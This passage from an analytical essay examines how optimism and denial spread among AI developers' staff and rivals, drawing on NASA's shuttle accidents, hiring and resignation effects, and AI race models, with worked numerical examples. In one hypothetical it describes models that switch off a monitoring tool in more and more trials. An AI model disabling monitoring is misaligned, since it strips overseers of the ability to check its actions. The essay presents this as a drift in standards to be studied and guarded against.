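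The manager has this influence because a manager's mistakes can harm the engineer, and rank alone would not be enough. If the manager's mistake harmed the engineer by only 0.1, with everything else the same, the comfort of denial would be worth 0.33. That is less than the 0.35 the engineer loses by mistakenly pressing on, so the engineer would stay realistic even under a manager in denial. An employee whose savings and career depend on an AI developer should therefore be more likely to adopt its chief executive's view than a contractor who could work elsewhere next month. Temperament also matters, because with the original numbers, engineers with an s below 0.2 always face bad news and those with an s above about 0.47 always deny it, whatever the manager does.

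Staff may also agree with the boss only outwardly. Bénabou contrasts his result with a model by the economist Canice Prendergast, in which subordinates slant their reports towards what they expect the manager to think but never come to believe it. Li and Van den Steen (2019) show in *Birds of a Feather . . . Enforce Social Norms?* why people may enforce norms that conflict with their own beliefs. A company where everyone sounds calm in meetings could contain many worried people, some of whom discourage colleagues from raising the subject.

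### Engineers and managers at NASA

The space shuttle programme fits poorly with the idea that confidence spreads from managers to their staff. Challenger broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, the physicist Richard Feynman's appendix to the presidential commission's report on the accident, found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from roughly 1 in 100, among working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, among management. Feynman pointed out that at management's figure, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. Two of the programme's 135 flights ended in disaster, a rate of about 1 in 68, which is close to the engineers' estimates.

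Managers' confidence doesn't always spread to their staff. When Feynman questioned engineers after the Challenger accident, their estimates of the risk of failure were roughly a thousand times higher than those of managers. Hindsight may have raised some of the engineers' figures, but it is unlikely to explain a difference that large.

The gap doesn't refute Proposition 4, because NASA may not have met the proposition's conditions. Feynman suggested that managers may have exaggerated to reassure the government so that it would keep paying, in which case they weren't in denial. Or they may have sincerely believed their figure, which he thought would show an almost incredible lack of communication with their own engineers. Bénabou's model requires the two groups to have had the same news, and in that case they had not. The engineers may also have had too little to lose from their managers'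 errors, or too little desire for comforting beliefs, to adopt the managers' optimism.

According to Astronomy magazine, groupthink remained the dominant explanation of the Challenger accident until 1996, when the sociologist Diane Vaughan published *The Challenger Launch Decision*. Vaughan studied how NASA had treated damage to the O-rings, the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rocket joints. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, engineers worked out what had gone wrong after each flight and fixed it, at one point by adding heat-resistant putty. Because the shuttle kept coming back, NASA came to regard the problem as an acceptable risk. Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance.

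In Vaughan's account, reviewers compared the latest damage with what the previous review had accepted, and the standard slipped without anyone deciding to lower it. An AI developer could drift in the same way. Suppose it approves a model that switches off a monitoring tool in four of a thousand trials, then approves each later model that does so up to 20% more often than the one before. After ten more models, it could be accepting almost 25 in a thousand, even though each increase would have looked small.

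The belief that Challenger's O-rings were safe enough formed among the managers and engineers closest to the boosters, not at the top. Times Higher Education's *Risk in the rules* quotes Vaughan on the "work group culture" they shared. Vaughan thought pressure from outside NASA did trickle down. Psych Safety, a site about workplace culture, summarises Vaughan's book as finding that nobody broke the rules or knowingly gambled with lives. If so, moral hazard cannot explain the launch, and wishful thinking may not be needed to explain it either, since people could simply have drawn too much reassurance from earlier successes.

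The space shuttle's 24 successful flights before the Challenger disaster were weak evidence that it was safe. If the chance of disaster was 1 in 100 per flight, there was still a 79% chance that all 24 would succeed. Someone who started out thinking that risks of 1 in 100 and 1 in 100,000 were equally likely should have raised their probability for the lower risk from 50% to only 56%.

Vaughan's and Feynman's accounts can both be true. An engineer can put the overall chance of disaster at 1 in 100 and still sign off on each known fault as understood, just as someone at an AI developer can worry about AI and still call a particular warning sign minor. The shared belief about the O-rings was also fragile. Engineers warned about the cold weather before the final launch, but they did not have enough data to convince NASA's managers.

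NASA later repeated the pattern. Insulating foam had struck the shuttle on many flights before a piece fatally damaged Columbia in 2003. The accident board, which Bénabou quotes, found that NASA's "optimistic organizational thinking" had undermined its decisions.

### Hiring people who already believe

Employees may share a leader's strong vision because they already agreed with it when they joined. In a 2005 model by the economist Eric Van den Steen, which Bénabou contrasts with his own, people start with different beliefs, keep them, and sort themselves through the job market, so managers who are sure of the right course attract employees who agree. This suits the company, because people who believe in a plan need less incentive to work on it and coordinate more easily. In later work on corporate culture, Van den Steen argued that people also prefer colleagues who share their beliefs because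 they trust them to make the right decisions. Shared experience then brings their views closer together.

Suppose half of all AI researchers think a developer's safety plan has a 90% chance of working, and the other half think it has a 50% chance. The developer offers pay worth 100 if the plan works and nothing if it fails, and another employer offers a guaranteed 70. The first group expects 90 from the developer and joins, while the second expects 50 and goes elsewhere. The average researcher gives the plan a 70% chance, but everyone at the developer gives it 90%, so a new recruit will find no reason among colleagues to doubt it.

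In an online discussion about why AI companies might act against their own staff's wishes, an OpenAI employee wrote that selective hiring was real, and that much of it came from applicants themselves, since many people who worry about human extinction refuse to join. But according to the employee, most staff saw their work as just a job and had no strong beliefs about where the technology was heading. The employee added that the company had roughly doubled in size every year, and that newcomers brought the cultures of their previous employers with them.

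After a company's staff has doubled three times, the original employees make up at most an eighth of it. The views of the people who apply will then affect what employees believe far more than the founders' efforts to persuade their colleagues.

An employee who has never thought hard about the risk is indifferent rather than optimistic. They aren't denying anything, but they are also unlikely to object to a release.

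Others in the discussion disagreed about who was responsible for this. One argued that a company filters its workforce if it discourages worried applicants and sidelines worried staff. Another agreed that the concern was important but urged caution, because when the evidence shows no filtering, a critic can always claim that it happens less directly.

### Choosing the option one overrates

People can also become too optimistic just by making a choice. *Rational Overoptimism (and Other Biases)* (Van den Steen, 2004) models rational people with different starting beliefs who choose whatever they think is most likely to succeed. People overrate some options and underrate others, and they are more likely to choose an option they overrate.

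Suppose a developer is choosing between three safety plans, each with a 60% chance of working. Its estimate for each plan is equally likely to be 40%, 60% or 80%, so the estimates are right on average. But it adopts the plan with the highest estimate, and that estimate averages about 73%. With ten plans to choose from, the average is nearly 80%. More uncertainty also raises it. If the estimates could be 30%, 60% or 90%, the highest of three would average 80%.

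The same arithmetic can make every developer think itself safer than its rivals. In the first case, the developer's estimates for the two plans it rejects average about 53%. If its rivals have adopted those plans, it will see a 20-point gap in its own favour where none exists. Each rival, with its own errors, can be just as sure that it is the safer one. Van den Steen also derives that people will tend to expect to outperform others, credit success to their own choices and blame failure on outside causes.

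A researcher with offers from three developers will tend to join the one whose safety culture they overrate most, so each company fills up with people who think too well of its safety culture. This can happen even if none of them wants to believe that their company is safe.

A careful statistician would expect the winning estimate to be too high and lower it. The people in Van den Steen's model don't, because their estimates differ due to different starting assumptions, and each person considers their own assumptions correct. *Good Choice, Bad Judgment* tested whether real people make this correction. In four studies, students and managers behaved as if they were unaware of the need for it and were too optimistic about what they chose. The bias was larger when there were many options, when the options' true values were close together and when people knew less about them. These conditions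 also describe research on controlling AI systems that do not exist yet.

This kind of optimism should exist before the choice, when people have nothing to justify, and disappear if somebody else assigns the option. But motivated belief should appear even when the stake is assigned. The students in Mayraz's wheat-price experiment did not choose to be farmers or bakers but were still biased, so choosing cannot be the whole explanation.

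### When the worried leave

Resignations can lower a company's average level of worry even if nobody becomes less worried. Suppose that 20 of a developer's 100 employees think there is a 30% chance that its work will cause a catastrophe, 60 think the chance is 10%, and 20 think it is 2%. The average is 12.4%. If the 20 most worried employees resign, the average drops to 8%.

Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years as a researcher at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced in September 2026 that he was leaving the industry. His was one of two resignations that drew wide attention that autumn. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he thought both companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure they are under, though he did not call it fake. PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*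 reports his charge that both companies care more about beating each other and their global competitors than about safety.

David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, quit in early October. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants*, reports his argument that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error" and can't go on that way as its models become more capable. He wanted the layers of backup and slow planning that nuclear plants use, so that no single human mistake could lead to disaster. His complaint resembles Vaughan's account of NASA, where engineers fixed each fault after it appeared and then flew again. Robinson also described his former colleagues as smart people who try to make good choices.

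Coxon had a financial reason to stay quiet. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he left Anthropic two months before any of his shares would have vested, and he said he no longer stood to gain from a higher valuation. This makes his warning more credible than one from someone with shares to protect. He still has a motive, though, because he resigned in protest and will look wiser if the danger turns out to be real.

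His testimony is also evidence against collective denial. He said that researchers inside the companies see the hazards clearly but carry on because they believe a competitor would move faster if they stopped. If he is right, his colleagues are not deceiving themselves about the danger, though they could still be deceiving themselves about what their rivals would do or how much their own presence helps.

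The reply from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, supports the same conclusion. Hubinger agreed with Coxon, put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10%, and said Anthropic had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe and was not clearly on track to have one. But he believed the company was trying its best, and he stayed. The two men seem to differ less about the danger than about whether working at Anthropic is a good response to it. If that is typical, resignations may barely change the average estimate of the risk inside a company, while raising the share of employees who believe their company is the right one to take it.

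Anthropic had not responded to Coxon when The Next Web reported his resignation. OpenAI responded to Robinson that it was tightening the security of its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and making sure its models do not become more capable than it can safely manage. Constantin also reports that OpenAI shelved the launch of a model that week after the model failed the company's own safety tests, which suggests that the company does not dismiss all bad news.

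OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026, though it says that safety concerns were not the reason. The OpenAI employee in the online discussion thought that most of the worried people who had left did so because they felt sidelined or unhappy, and that many who cared a great deal found the work very stressful. Bénabou's model would predict this stress, because in it a realist among colleagues in denial fares worst. Leaving can help a realist avoid a loss to the company's shares or reputation, but not a worldwide catastrophe.

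On October 8, 2026, deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio published an essay called "If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies", urging more employees to quit. Enough departures might slow a developer down or alarm its board and the public, but a small number would mainly leave the company with staff who are less worried.

The people who stay can also catch problems that others would miss. If each worried employee has an independent 20% chance of spotting a dangerous flaw before release, the chance that at least one of them spots it is 89% with ten such employees, 67% with five, and 36% with two. Another participant in the online discussion added that staff often think a leading company can use its influence to promote good policies, or take cheap precautions that a less careful successor would skip. That can be a sound argument, but the participant was troubled that people at so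 many different companies believe their own company would use its power better than whoever replaced it.

Worried employees who stay at a company and those who leave can both misjudge that choice in their own favour. Those who stay keep a salary and interesting work, so it is comfortable for them to believe they do more good inside, just as it is comfortable for those who left to believe they could have done nothing there. The case for staying depends on whether worried employees change decisions, which is easier to check than anyone's sincerity. A company could count how often their objections delayed or altered a release.

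### Telling the routes apart

A single survey cannot show how a developer's staff became optimistic. Finding out would take repeated surveys, with a confidential code linking each person's answers from one year to the next.

| Route | What the surveys should show |
|---|---|
| Following the leader | People's estimates move towards their manager's after they join, most of all among those whom the manager's mistakes could hurt most |
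| Hiring | Recruits are already more optimistic than other researchers on their first day |
| Choosing what one overrates | People rate the plan they chose above plans that someone assigned to them, and did so before choosing |
| Exit | People who later resign were more worried than their colleagues while still employed |

In the company of 100 from the last example, the 20 most worried employees leave, and the remaining 80 have an average estimate of 8%. A year later, those 80 average 7%, and 20 new recruits average 4%. The company's average has fallen from 12.4% to 6.4%, which looks like growing confidence. But if the 80 had not changed their minds, it would still have fallen to 7.2%, so turnover accounts for 5.2 of the 6 points.

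The remaining 0.8 points could come from the manager, from colleagues or from good evidence that the company's models had become safer. Reorganisations can help separate these causes. If a team gets a new manager and its test results stay the same, a shift in the team's estimates towards the new manager's view suggests influence from above. Survey answers would have to be anonymous, even to the manager, or they might only reflect what people think the manager wants to hear.

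## What does optimism about safety do to a race?

Developers can race recklessly even when they judge the danger correctly, so a reckless race does not by itself show that anyone is deluded. Optimism matters because it adds to the risk that developers would take even with accurate beliefs. Rivalry may also change what developers believe, but it is easier to see how a belief affects behaviour if we hold the belief fixed.

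### Racing with accurate beliefs

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of an AI race. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, the speed it could reach without any precautions, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's s is the probability that its AI causes no disaster.

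A disaster gives every team a payoff of 0. Without one, the winner gets 1 and each loser gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. A team doesn't mind losing when e is 0, and minds it as much as a disaster when e is 1.

Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader is ahead by 0.2, and e is 0.5. The leader would like to be as safe as possible, but the runner-up can overtake by taking fewer precautions. If the leader chooses a safety level of s, the runner-up can overtake by choosing about s − 0.2, which is also its expected payoff. Its expected payoff from staying behind is 0.5s. The two payoffs are equal when s is 0.4. Above that level the runner-up would do better by overtaking, so the leader chooses 0.4, and the race ends in disaster 60% of the time. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) restates the general formula, in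 which the winner's safety is its lead in capability divided by e, up to a maximum of 1.

Everyone in this example knows the risk exactly. Extra teams make matters worse because the top two are then likely to be closer together. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average chance of disaster is as follows:

| | Enmity of 0.5 | Enmity of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Two teams | 42% | 67% |
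| Five teams | 67% | 83% |

In this model, a team that takes no precautions is certain to cause a disaster, so the percentages are useful for comparing races but not as forecasts.

*Racing to the Precipice* finds that danger can rise when teams know more about each other's capabilities, because teams that discover they are close together cut their precautions. However, its model assumes that even the smallest lead guarantees victory, which makes competition unusually intense when teams are close. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* finds that public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge unless small leads are highly decisive, because teams may also learn that they are far apart and compete less.

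When accurate beliefs produce the danger, changing the payoffs might remove it, but correcting beliefs won't. Bova and colleagues study a windfall clause, under which developers promise to give away a share of any enormous profits. If the teams in the example pledged half the prize to causes they valued as highly as winning, losing would hurt half as much, and the leader could raise its safety from 0.4 to 0.8.

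### Racing for a prize with negative value

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of cognitive tasks at least as well as people. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which raises its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the chance that AGI ends in catastrophe. If the same total resources are split among more firms, the firms put more into speed and less into safety, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

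The model also has a critical market size, and a firm that achieves AGI can expect to gain from it only if the market is smaller than that. In larger markets the expected value is negative, but firms race anyway. Dziuda explains in a 2026 article from UChicago Harris, the public policy school where two of the three economists work, that a catastrophe would harm a firm whether or not it had raced, so it may as well try to win.

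A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Two equally matched firms compete for a prize of 100. Whoever wins, there is a 40% chance of a catastrophe in which each firm would lose 200. The winner's expected payoff is 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 200, or −20. A firm that drops out while its rival continues expects −80. If it stays in, it has an even chance of winning and expects −50. Both firms therefore continue, although each would get 0 if both stopped.

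Leaders who warn of catastrophe while building the technology could therefore be sincere. Their calls for regulation could be sincere too, since a rule that binds every firm would free each one from the pressure to keep up. This matches Jacob Coxon's account of why his former colleagues carry on, though it doesn't show that they are right about their competitors.

In these results, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI forward, but the effect on the risk of catastrophe reverses at the critical market size. According to UChicago Harris, when there are few firms, extra resources can make them safer because they can spend more on both safety and speed, so limiting computing power could make them less safe. Mergers can help in some circumstances, as can a cautious public project. If a firm credibly commits to going slowly, its competitors should slow down too.

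Other models differ on the effects of competition. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, Polborn (2025) considers rivals whose unsafe activity threatens them all if it passes an unknown threshold. In his model, the danger arises when a second player joins the first, but everyone becomes less reckless as more players join. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) show that firms may rush to be first or may wait too long, hoping to learn from a rival's experience. Firms are more likely to rush when their technologies are similar.

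### When the size of the disaster drops out

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a bleaker conclusion by giving the players less to decide. Two rivals can each deploy AGI or wait, and the first to deploy takes the whole prize, V. Deployment costs I and is safe with probability π. If it is unsafe, both players lose D. Their expected payoffs are

Leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I

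Follower: −(1 − π)D

The expected loss from disaster is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares leading with following. The player prefers to lead once V exceeds I/π, however large D is.

Suppose I is 10, π is 0.8 and D is 500. Each player wants to be first if the prize is worth more than 12.5, but deploying has a positive expected value only if the prize is worth more than 137.5. Tan calls the range between these figures the "suicide region". Doubling D raises the upper figure to 262.5 and leaves the lower one unchanged, so a worse disaster widens the range without deterring anyone.

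The cancellation depends on the assumption that the rival will deploy immediately, and at the same risk, if the first player waits. In Tan's model, longer research makes AGI safer, so if the rival also waited, both would face less danger. Tan notes that in another model, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, mutual restraint can be stable before a race begins, provided the harm from a disaster exceeds the advantage of being first. Tan's result applies to the last stage of a race already under way.

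It also shows that, at that stage, general optimism about AGI matters less than a player's belief that it is safer than its rival. If both players become too confident about AGI in general and put π at 0.95 for everyone, the value at which they want to be first falls only from 12.5 to about 10.5, because they were already ignoring the cost of disaster. A player that thinks it is safer than its rival also believes that deploying first prevents a more dangerous deployment. This belief adds D × (π_self − π_rival) to the appeal of leading, which Tan calls the saviour premium.

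With D at 500, a player that puts its own chance of safety at 80% and its rival's at 78% gains a premium of 10. This cancels the whole cost of deployment, so the player would want to go first even if the prize were worthless. The premium grows with D, so a developer that fears catastrophe more has a stronger reason to hurry if it also believes it is safer than its rival.

Tan cites public arguments by Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman as examples of this reasoning. At most one of their companies can be the safest. If one is, its haste lowers the risk compared with letting a rival go first. The others add to the danger while believing they are reducing it. The difference of two percentage points in the example is far smaller than anyone could measure for a system nobody has built, so a slight bias in a developer's view of itself could change its conclusion.

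### Developers who disagree about the price of safety

A developer may also be optimistic about how much work safety will take. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model developers who buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. Better performance raises a developer's chance of winning. The odds that its system is safe are

A X^α p^(−θ)

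where X is the computing power it spends on safety and p is the system's performance. The exponent α measures how quickly safety improves with spending, and θ measures how much harder better performance makes it. Developers disagree about A, the productivity of safety work. One that believes A is high thinks safety is cheap. Each knows what the other believes, and neither changes its mind.

A simple case shows how this belief affects a developer's own safety. The odds are A times X, and the true value of A is 10. The developer has a 50% chance of winning, and only the winner can cause a disaster. The prize is worth 1, a disaster causes a loss of 1, and each unit of computing power costs 0.1. Performance stays fixed, and the developer buys safety until another unit no longer seems worth the price.

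| Developer's belief about A | Spending on safety | Risk it expects if it wins | Actual risk if it wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 (optimistic) | 0.475 | 5% | 17% |
| 10 (accurate) | 0.9 | 10% | 10% |
| 2.5 (pessimistic) | 1.6 | 20% | 6% |
| 0.1 (despairing) | 0 | 100% | 100% |

The optimist spends about half as much on safety as the accurate developer and expects half the risk, but its actual risk is much higher. The moderate pessimist is the safest of the four, yet the optimist sounds safer than the accurate developer, so a company's stated confidence could be a poor guide to its safety. Pessimism helps only up to a point, because a developer that thinks safety work achieves almost nothing has no reason to fund it.

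Jensen and colleagues use their fuller model to ask which developer a government should help with cheaper computing power. If only the winner can cause a disaster, and the developers' beliefs about how expensive safety is differ enough, helping the one that thinks it is expensive makes the race safer. This no longer holds if the loser can also cause a disaster. Helping a developer that is only somewhat more pessimistic than its rival often makes the race less safe. They found these results by computing many cases, not by proving them.

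They explain a similar reversal when developers differ in how bad they think a disaster would be. Helping the more worried developer puts pressure on its rival, which cuts corners to keep up, and the worried developer may not be able to make up for the lost safety. Helping the less worried one relieves pressure on the developer most likely to cut corners. A government that wants to back the "responsible" company would therefore need to know that the company actually is much more careful than the others.

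### Can false confidence be an advantage?

Optimism can benefit the optimist by changing what rivals do. Kyle and Wang (1997), in *Speculation Duopoly with Agreement to Disagree*, studied two traders with private information about an asset. An overconfident trader can make more money than a rational opponent, and more than they would make if they were rational themselves. Overconfidence commits the trader to trading aggressively, and the opponent does better by trading less than by being equally aggressive.

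Kyle and Wang compare this with two firms that choose how much to produce. Suppose the price is 12 minus their combined output, and production is free. Two accurate managers each produce 4, the price is 4, and each firm earns 16. If one firm instead hires a manager who always overestimates the price by 3, that manager produces 6. The accurate rival, knowing this, cuts its output to 3, since producing more would push the price down further.

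| | Rival's manager is accurate | Rival's manager is overconfident |
|---|---|---|
| Firm's manager is accurate | 16 | 9 |
| Firm's manager is overconfident | 18 | 10 |

The table gives the firm's own profit. Whatever the rival does, the firm earns more with an overconfident manager, so both firms hire one and each earns 10 instead of the 16 it would earn if neither did. Kyle and Wang find the same outcome for two investment funds under some conditions. Competition doesn't necessarily eliminate overconfident people, even when their judgments are wrong and rivals know it.

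For a developer's optimism to deter a rival in an AI race, the rival must notice it and find competing less worthwhile as a result. A developer that is far behind might respond to a leader's determination by giving up on the most capable models and selling cheaper ones. Investors might also refuse to fund a rival if the leader seems certain to win. The public could benefit if the leader then felt secure enough to slow down. In the model by Jensen and colleagues, a large enough advantage for one developer brings the risk of disaster close to zero, because that developer no longer has to worry about performance.

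The trick fails when the rival is close enough to respond by speeding up. In the earlier race with a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, suppose the runner-up overestimates its own safety by 0.05 and the leader knows this. Overtaking now seems to the runner-up to be worth s − 0.15 instead of s − 0.2. To stop it from overtaking, the leader has to lower its own safety from 0.4 to 0.3. The same calculation shows what happens when the runner-up makes other mistakes of the same size:

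| What the runner-up overestimates | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.40 | 60% |
| Its own safety | 0.30 | 70% |
| Everyone's safety | 0.35 | 65% |
| The leader's safety | 0.45 | 55% |

The runner-up's optimism about its own safety lowers both teams' expected payoffs and makes a disaster more likely, without helping the runner-up win. This happens even though the winning team has made no mistake. If the runner-up instead overestimates the leader's safety, payoffs rise and a disaster becomes less likely, because losing to the leader seems less frightening. A developer's unfounded trust in its competitors could therefore make a race safer.

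The model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues supports the same conclusion. If rivals slow down when one firm is credibly cautious, they can be expected to speed up when it visibly hurries. False confidence is thus most likely to benefit a developer with a large lead, and least likely to benefit one of several developers that are nearly level. The second case looks closer to the truth in late 2026, with the top American developers releasing models of similar strength within weeks of each other.

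### The most optimistic developer moves first

Even if developers are right on average, the one that acts may be wrong. Tan connects the saviour premium with the unilateralist's curse, a problem that the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described in 2016. It arises when any one of several well-intentioned people can take an action that affects everyone. Whether the action happens then depends on whoever judges it most favourably. Unlike the saviour premium, the curse doesn't require rivalry or a belief that others are less safe.

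Suppose that releasing a certain kind of model would do more harm than good, with a true value of −1. Five developers each estimate this value independently. Their estimates are right on average, with normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 1. Each developer releases the model if its estimate is above zero. A single developer would make this mistake about 16% of the time, but at least one of the five would make it 58% of the time. With ten developers, the figure is 82%.

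A small shared bias makes this much worse. If all five estimates are too high by 0.5 on average, the chance of a release rises from 58% to 84%. The four most cautious developers can't prevent a release, because their restraint has no effect on the fifth.

The developer that releases the model may have had the largest error without deceiving itself, much as a company tends to adopt the safety plan it overrates most. It could still have allowed for this, because four competent rivals holding back on similar evidence is a reason to reconsider. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg argued that developers in this position should give weight to what the others think instead of relying on their own judgment. If the five unbiased developers agreed to release only when at least three of them favoured it, the chance of a release would fall from 58% to about 3%.

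Rivalry makes such deference harder, because a developer may suspect that the others are holding back only because they are behind, or that they want it to hold back too. The example overstates the problem if developers make the same errors, as they may when they read the same research and use similar tests. If their estimates were identical, five developers would be no more likely to make the mistake than one. The curse can also work in reverse where any one developer or regulator can block a beneficial release, because the most pessimistic of them then decides.

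Polborn's model produces a similar result even though its players make no errors of judgment. Given how much each player values winning, only the most reckless one determines which levels of dangerous activity can be stable. Replacing an average developer with a careful one would therefore not change the danger, but restraining the most reckless one could.

### Racing when the risk is on the screen

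*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) shows how people race when they know the odds. Online participants played in pairs as rival companies. In each round, each player chose Safe development (one step forward) or Unsafe (1.5 steps). The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one.

The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. Unsafe choices also brought more money in each round, whatever the other player did. But the winner, or both players in a tie, could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The screen showed each player's current risk throughout.

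These payoffs gave people good reason to take some risk. In a race of nine rounds, the average length under the rules, two players who always chose Safe would each earn 59 units. If one of them chose Unsafe once, that player would win outright and earn about 99 units on average, even in the group with a 90% maximum. But if both always chose Unsafe in that group, each would earn only about 7 on average.

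Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people, of whom 340 finished, and their main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. Participants chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was either 60% or 90%. Before collecting the data, the researchers had predicted a difference between the two higher levels, but they did not find one. They had also predicted that people's appetite for risk, measured by a separate choice between gambles, would influence their choices in the race, but they found no such effect.

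The other player's behaviour mattered more. After an opponent chose Unsafe, a participant's odds of choosing it in the next round were about 2.3 times as high, enough to raise a 50% chance to about 70%.

The effect of falling behind, which gives the study its title, is smaller and less certain. When both players had just chosen Safe, being one step further behind raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a third, enough to move a 50% chance to 57%. The result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant (p = 0.113) in an analysis that left out participants' first-round choices. After a participant had chosen Unsafe, the pattern reversed, and those further ahead were more likely to choose Unsafe again. The researchers had not planned these analyses, and they warn that the links between one round and the next may not be causal. The study gives fairly good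 evidence that people respond to a rival's risk-taking, but only weak evidence that falling behind makes them take more risks.

The experiment also counts against the idea that unsafe racing comes mainly from people who enjoy risk. Participants did not need to misjudge the danger to race unsafely, since they had passed a test on the rules and could see their risk at every step. This supports the models in which developers race with accurate beliefs. But the setback harmed only the player who had taken the risk, so the experiment did not include a shared catastrophe or moral hazard.

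Misjudgment may still have played a part. The researchers did not ask participants how likely they thought a setback was, and people who behave the same way at 60% and 90% may not have fully taken in the number on the screen. Developers are not given a probability, so a future experiment could give players only ambiguous evidence about the risk and pay them for accurate estimates. This could test whether people who see a rival choose Unsafe also begin to believe that Unsafe is less dangerous.

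## When does one developer's denial make its rivals deny too?

The race models in the last section hold each developer's beliefs fixed. Bénabou's model lets beliefs respond to what others do, and it can apply to people at different companies. Rival developers can hurt one another badly, since one company's accident could bring strict regulation on all of them, frighten away their customers or, at worst, kill everyone, including their staff. If such harm spreads denial among colleagues, it could also do so among competitors.

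This argument is common in informal discussion but missing from formal models. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a catalogue of arguments about AI risk, records six speakers who think complacency and denial are delaying work on safety. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reviews earlier models of AI races and mentions none with motivated beliefs. The version below is therefore new. It uses Bénabou's general payoffs for groups whose members affect one another in different ways, and all its numbers are invented.

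### A race in which everyone hears the bad news

Suppose n developers see the same evidence about whether the next generation of AI systems is safe. The news is good with probability q. After bad news, each developer either accepts it and holds back, or denies it and presses on.

- If the systems are safe, a developer that presses on earns v, and each rival that does so costs it r through business stealing.
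- If they are unsafe, each developer that presses on does harm d to every developer, itself included.
- Holding back brings 0.

As before, c is the effort of pressing on, m the direct burden of denial, δ the weight of later payoffs and s the weight of hope and dread. If we leave out m and δ for now, a developer that denies bad news loses c from the effort and d from its own mistake. It gains a more comfortable view of the future.

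If its rivals are realists, a developer that accepts the news looks forward to 0, and one that denies it looks forward to v − (n − 1)r. Dividing the loss by this difference, with m and δ restored, gives the highest s at which collective realism is stable:

(m/δ + c + δd) / [v − (n − 1)r]

If its rivals are in denial, accepting the news means expecting to lose (n − 1)d. A habitual denier still gives bad news a probability of 1 − q, so it looks forward to q[v − (n − 1)r] − (1 − q)nd. Collective denial is stable once s reaches

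(m/δ + c + δd) / (q[v − (n − 1)r + nd] − d)

Let q be 0.9, δ 1, m 0, c 0.2, v 2, d 1 and r 0.2.

| Number of developers | Realism is stable up to an s of | Denial is stable from an s of |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 0.86 | 0.31 |

When s is 0.4, a single developer always accepts bad news, and so do two rivals. Three or four developers can either all accept it or all deny it. If there are four and the others deny, a developer that accepts the news expects to lose 3, while one that habitually denies it expects to gain 0.86. Multiplying the difference of 3.86 by s gives 1.54 in comfort, which is more than the 1.2 a developer loses by denying. With only two developers, the comfort is 0.97, too little to make up for that loss.

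More rivals also make realism more secure, because developers take business from one another and so each has less to hope for. The good outcome is worth 2 to a lone developer but only 1.4 to one of four. Competition therefore strengthens both collective denial and collective realism, and which one occurs depends more on what developers expect of one another. Collective denial would add to the danger that Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find in crowded races between firms with accurate beliefs.

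Adding a rival makes denial easier to sustain exactly when d is greater than r, because each rival adds d to what a realist dreads and subtracts r from what a denier hopes for. If d is only 0.1, the threshold for denial rises slightly, from 0.17 with one developer to 0.20 with four.

That is not reassuring, because realism is then stable only up to an s of 0.15 with one developer and 0.21 with four. At an s of 0.4, denial is the only outcome, however many developers there are. A developer suffers so little from its own mistakes that it can believe whatever it likes. This case may be more realistic if the public would bear most of the harm from a dangerous model, and rivalry would then have little to do with the denial.

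Extra rivals lower the threshold for denial even when they don't add to the total harm, as they do in the first example, where four developers in denial do four times as much harm as one. If the total stays at 4 and the developers cause equal shares of it, the threshold is 3.0 with one developer, 0.68 with two and 0.31 with four. The threshold falls because each developer causes less of the harm it suffers, so it can prevent less of its loss by accepting the truth. Splitting the harm also weakens realism, which is stable up to 2.1 with one developer but only 0.86 with four.

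### How many rivals it takes

Suppose there are four realistic developers and s is 0.4. If one starts denying the news, the others expect a loss of 1 if they accept it and a gain of 1.4 if they deny it. The comfort of denial is worth 0.96 to them, less than the 1.2 of harm it does them, so they stay realistic. If two are in denial, the comfort rises to 1.36 and the remaining two deny the news too. If one developer's error did 2 units of damage to everyone instead of the usual 1, its denial alone would be enough to make the rest deny, much as a manager's denial can spread to the staff.

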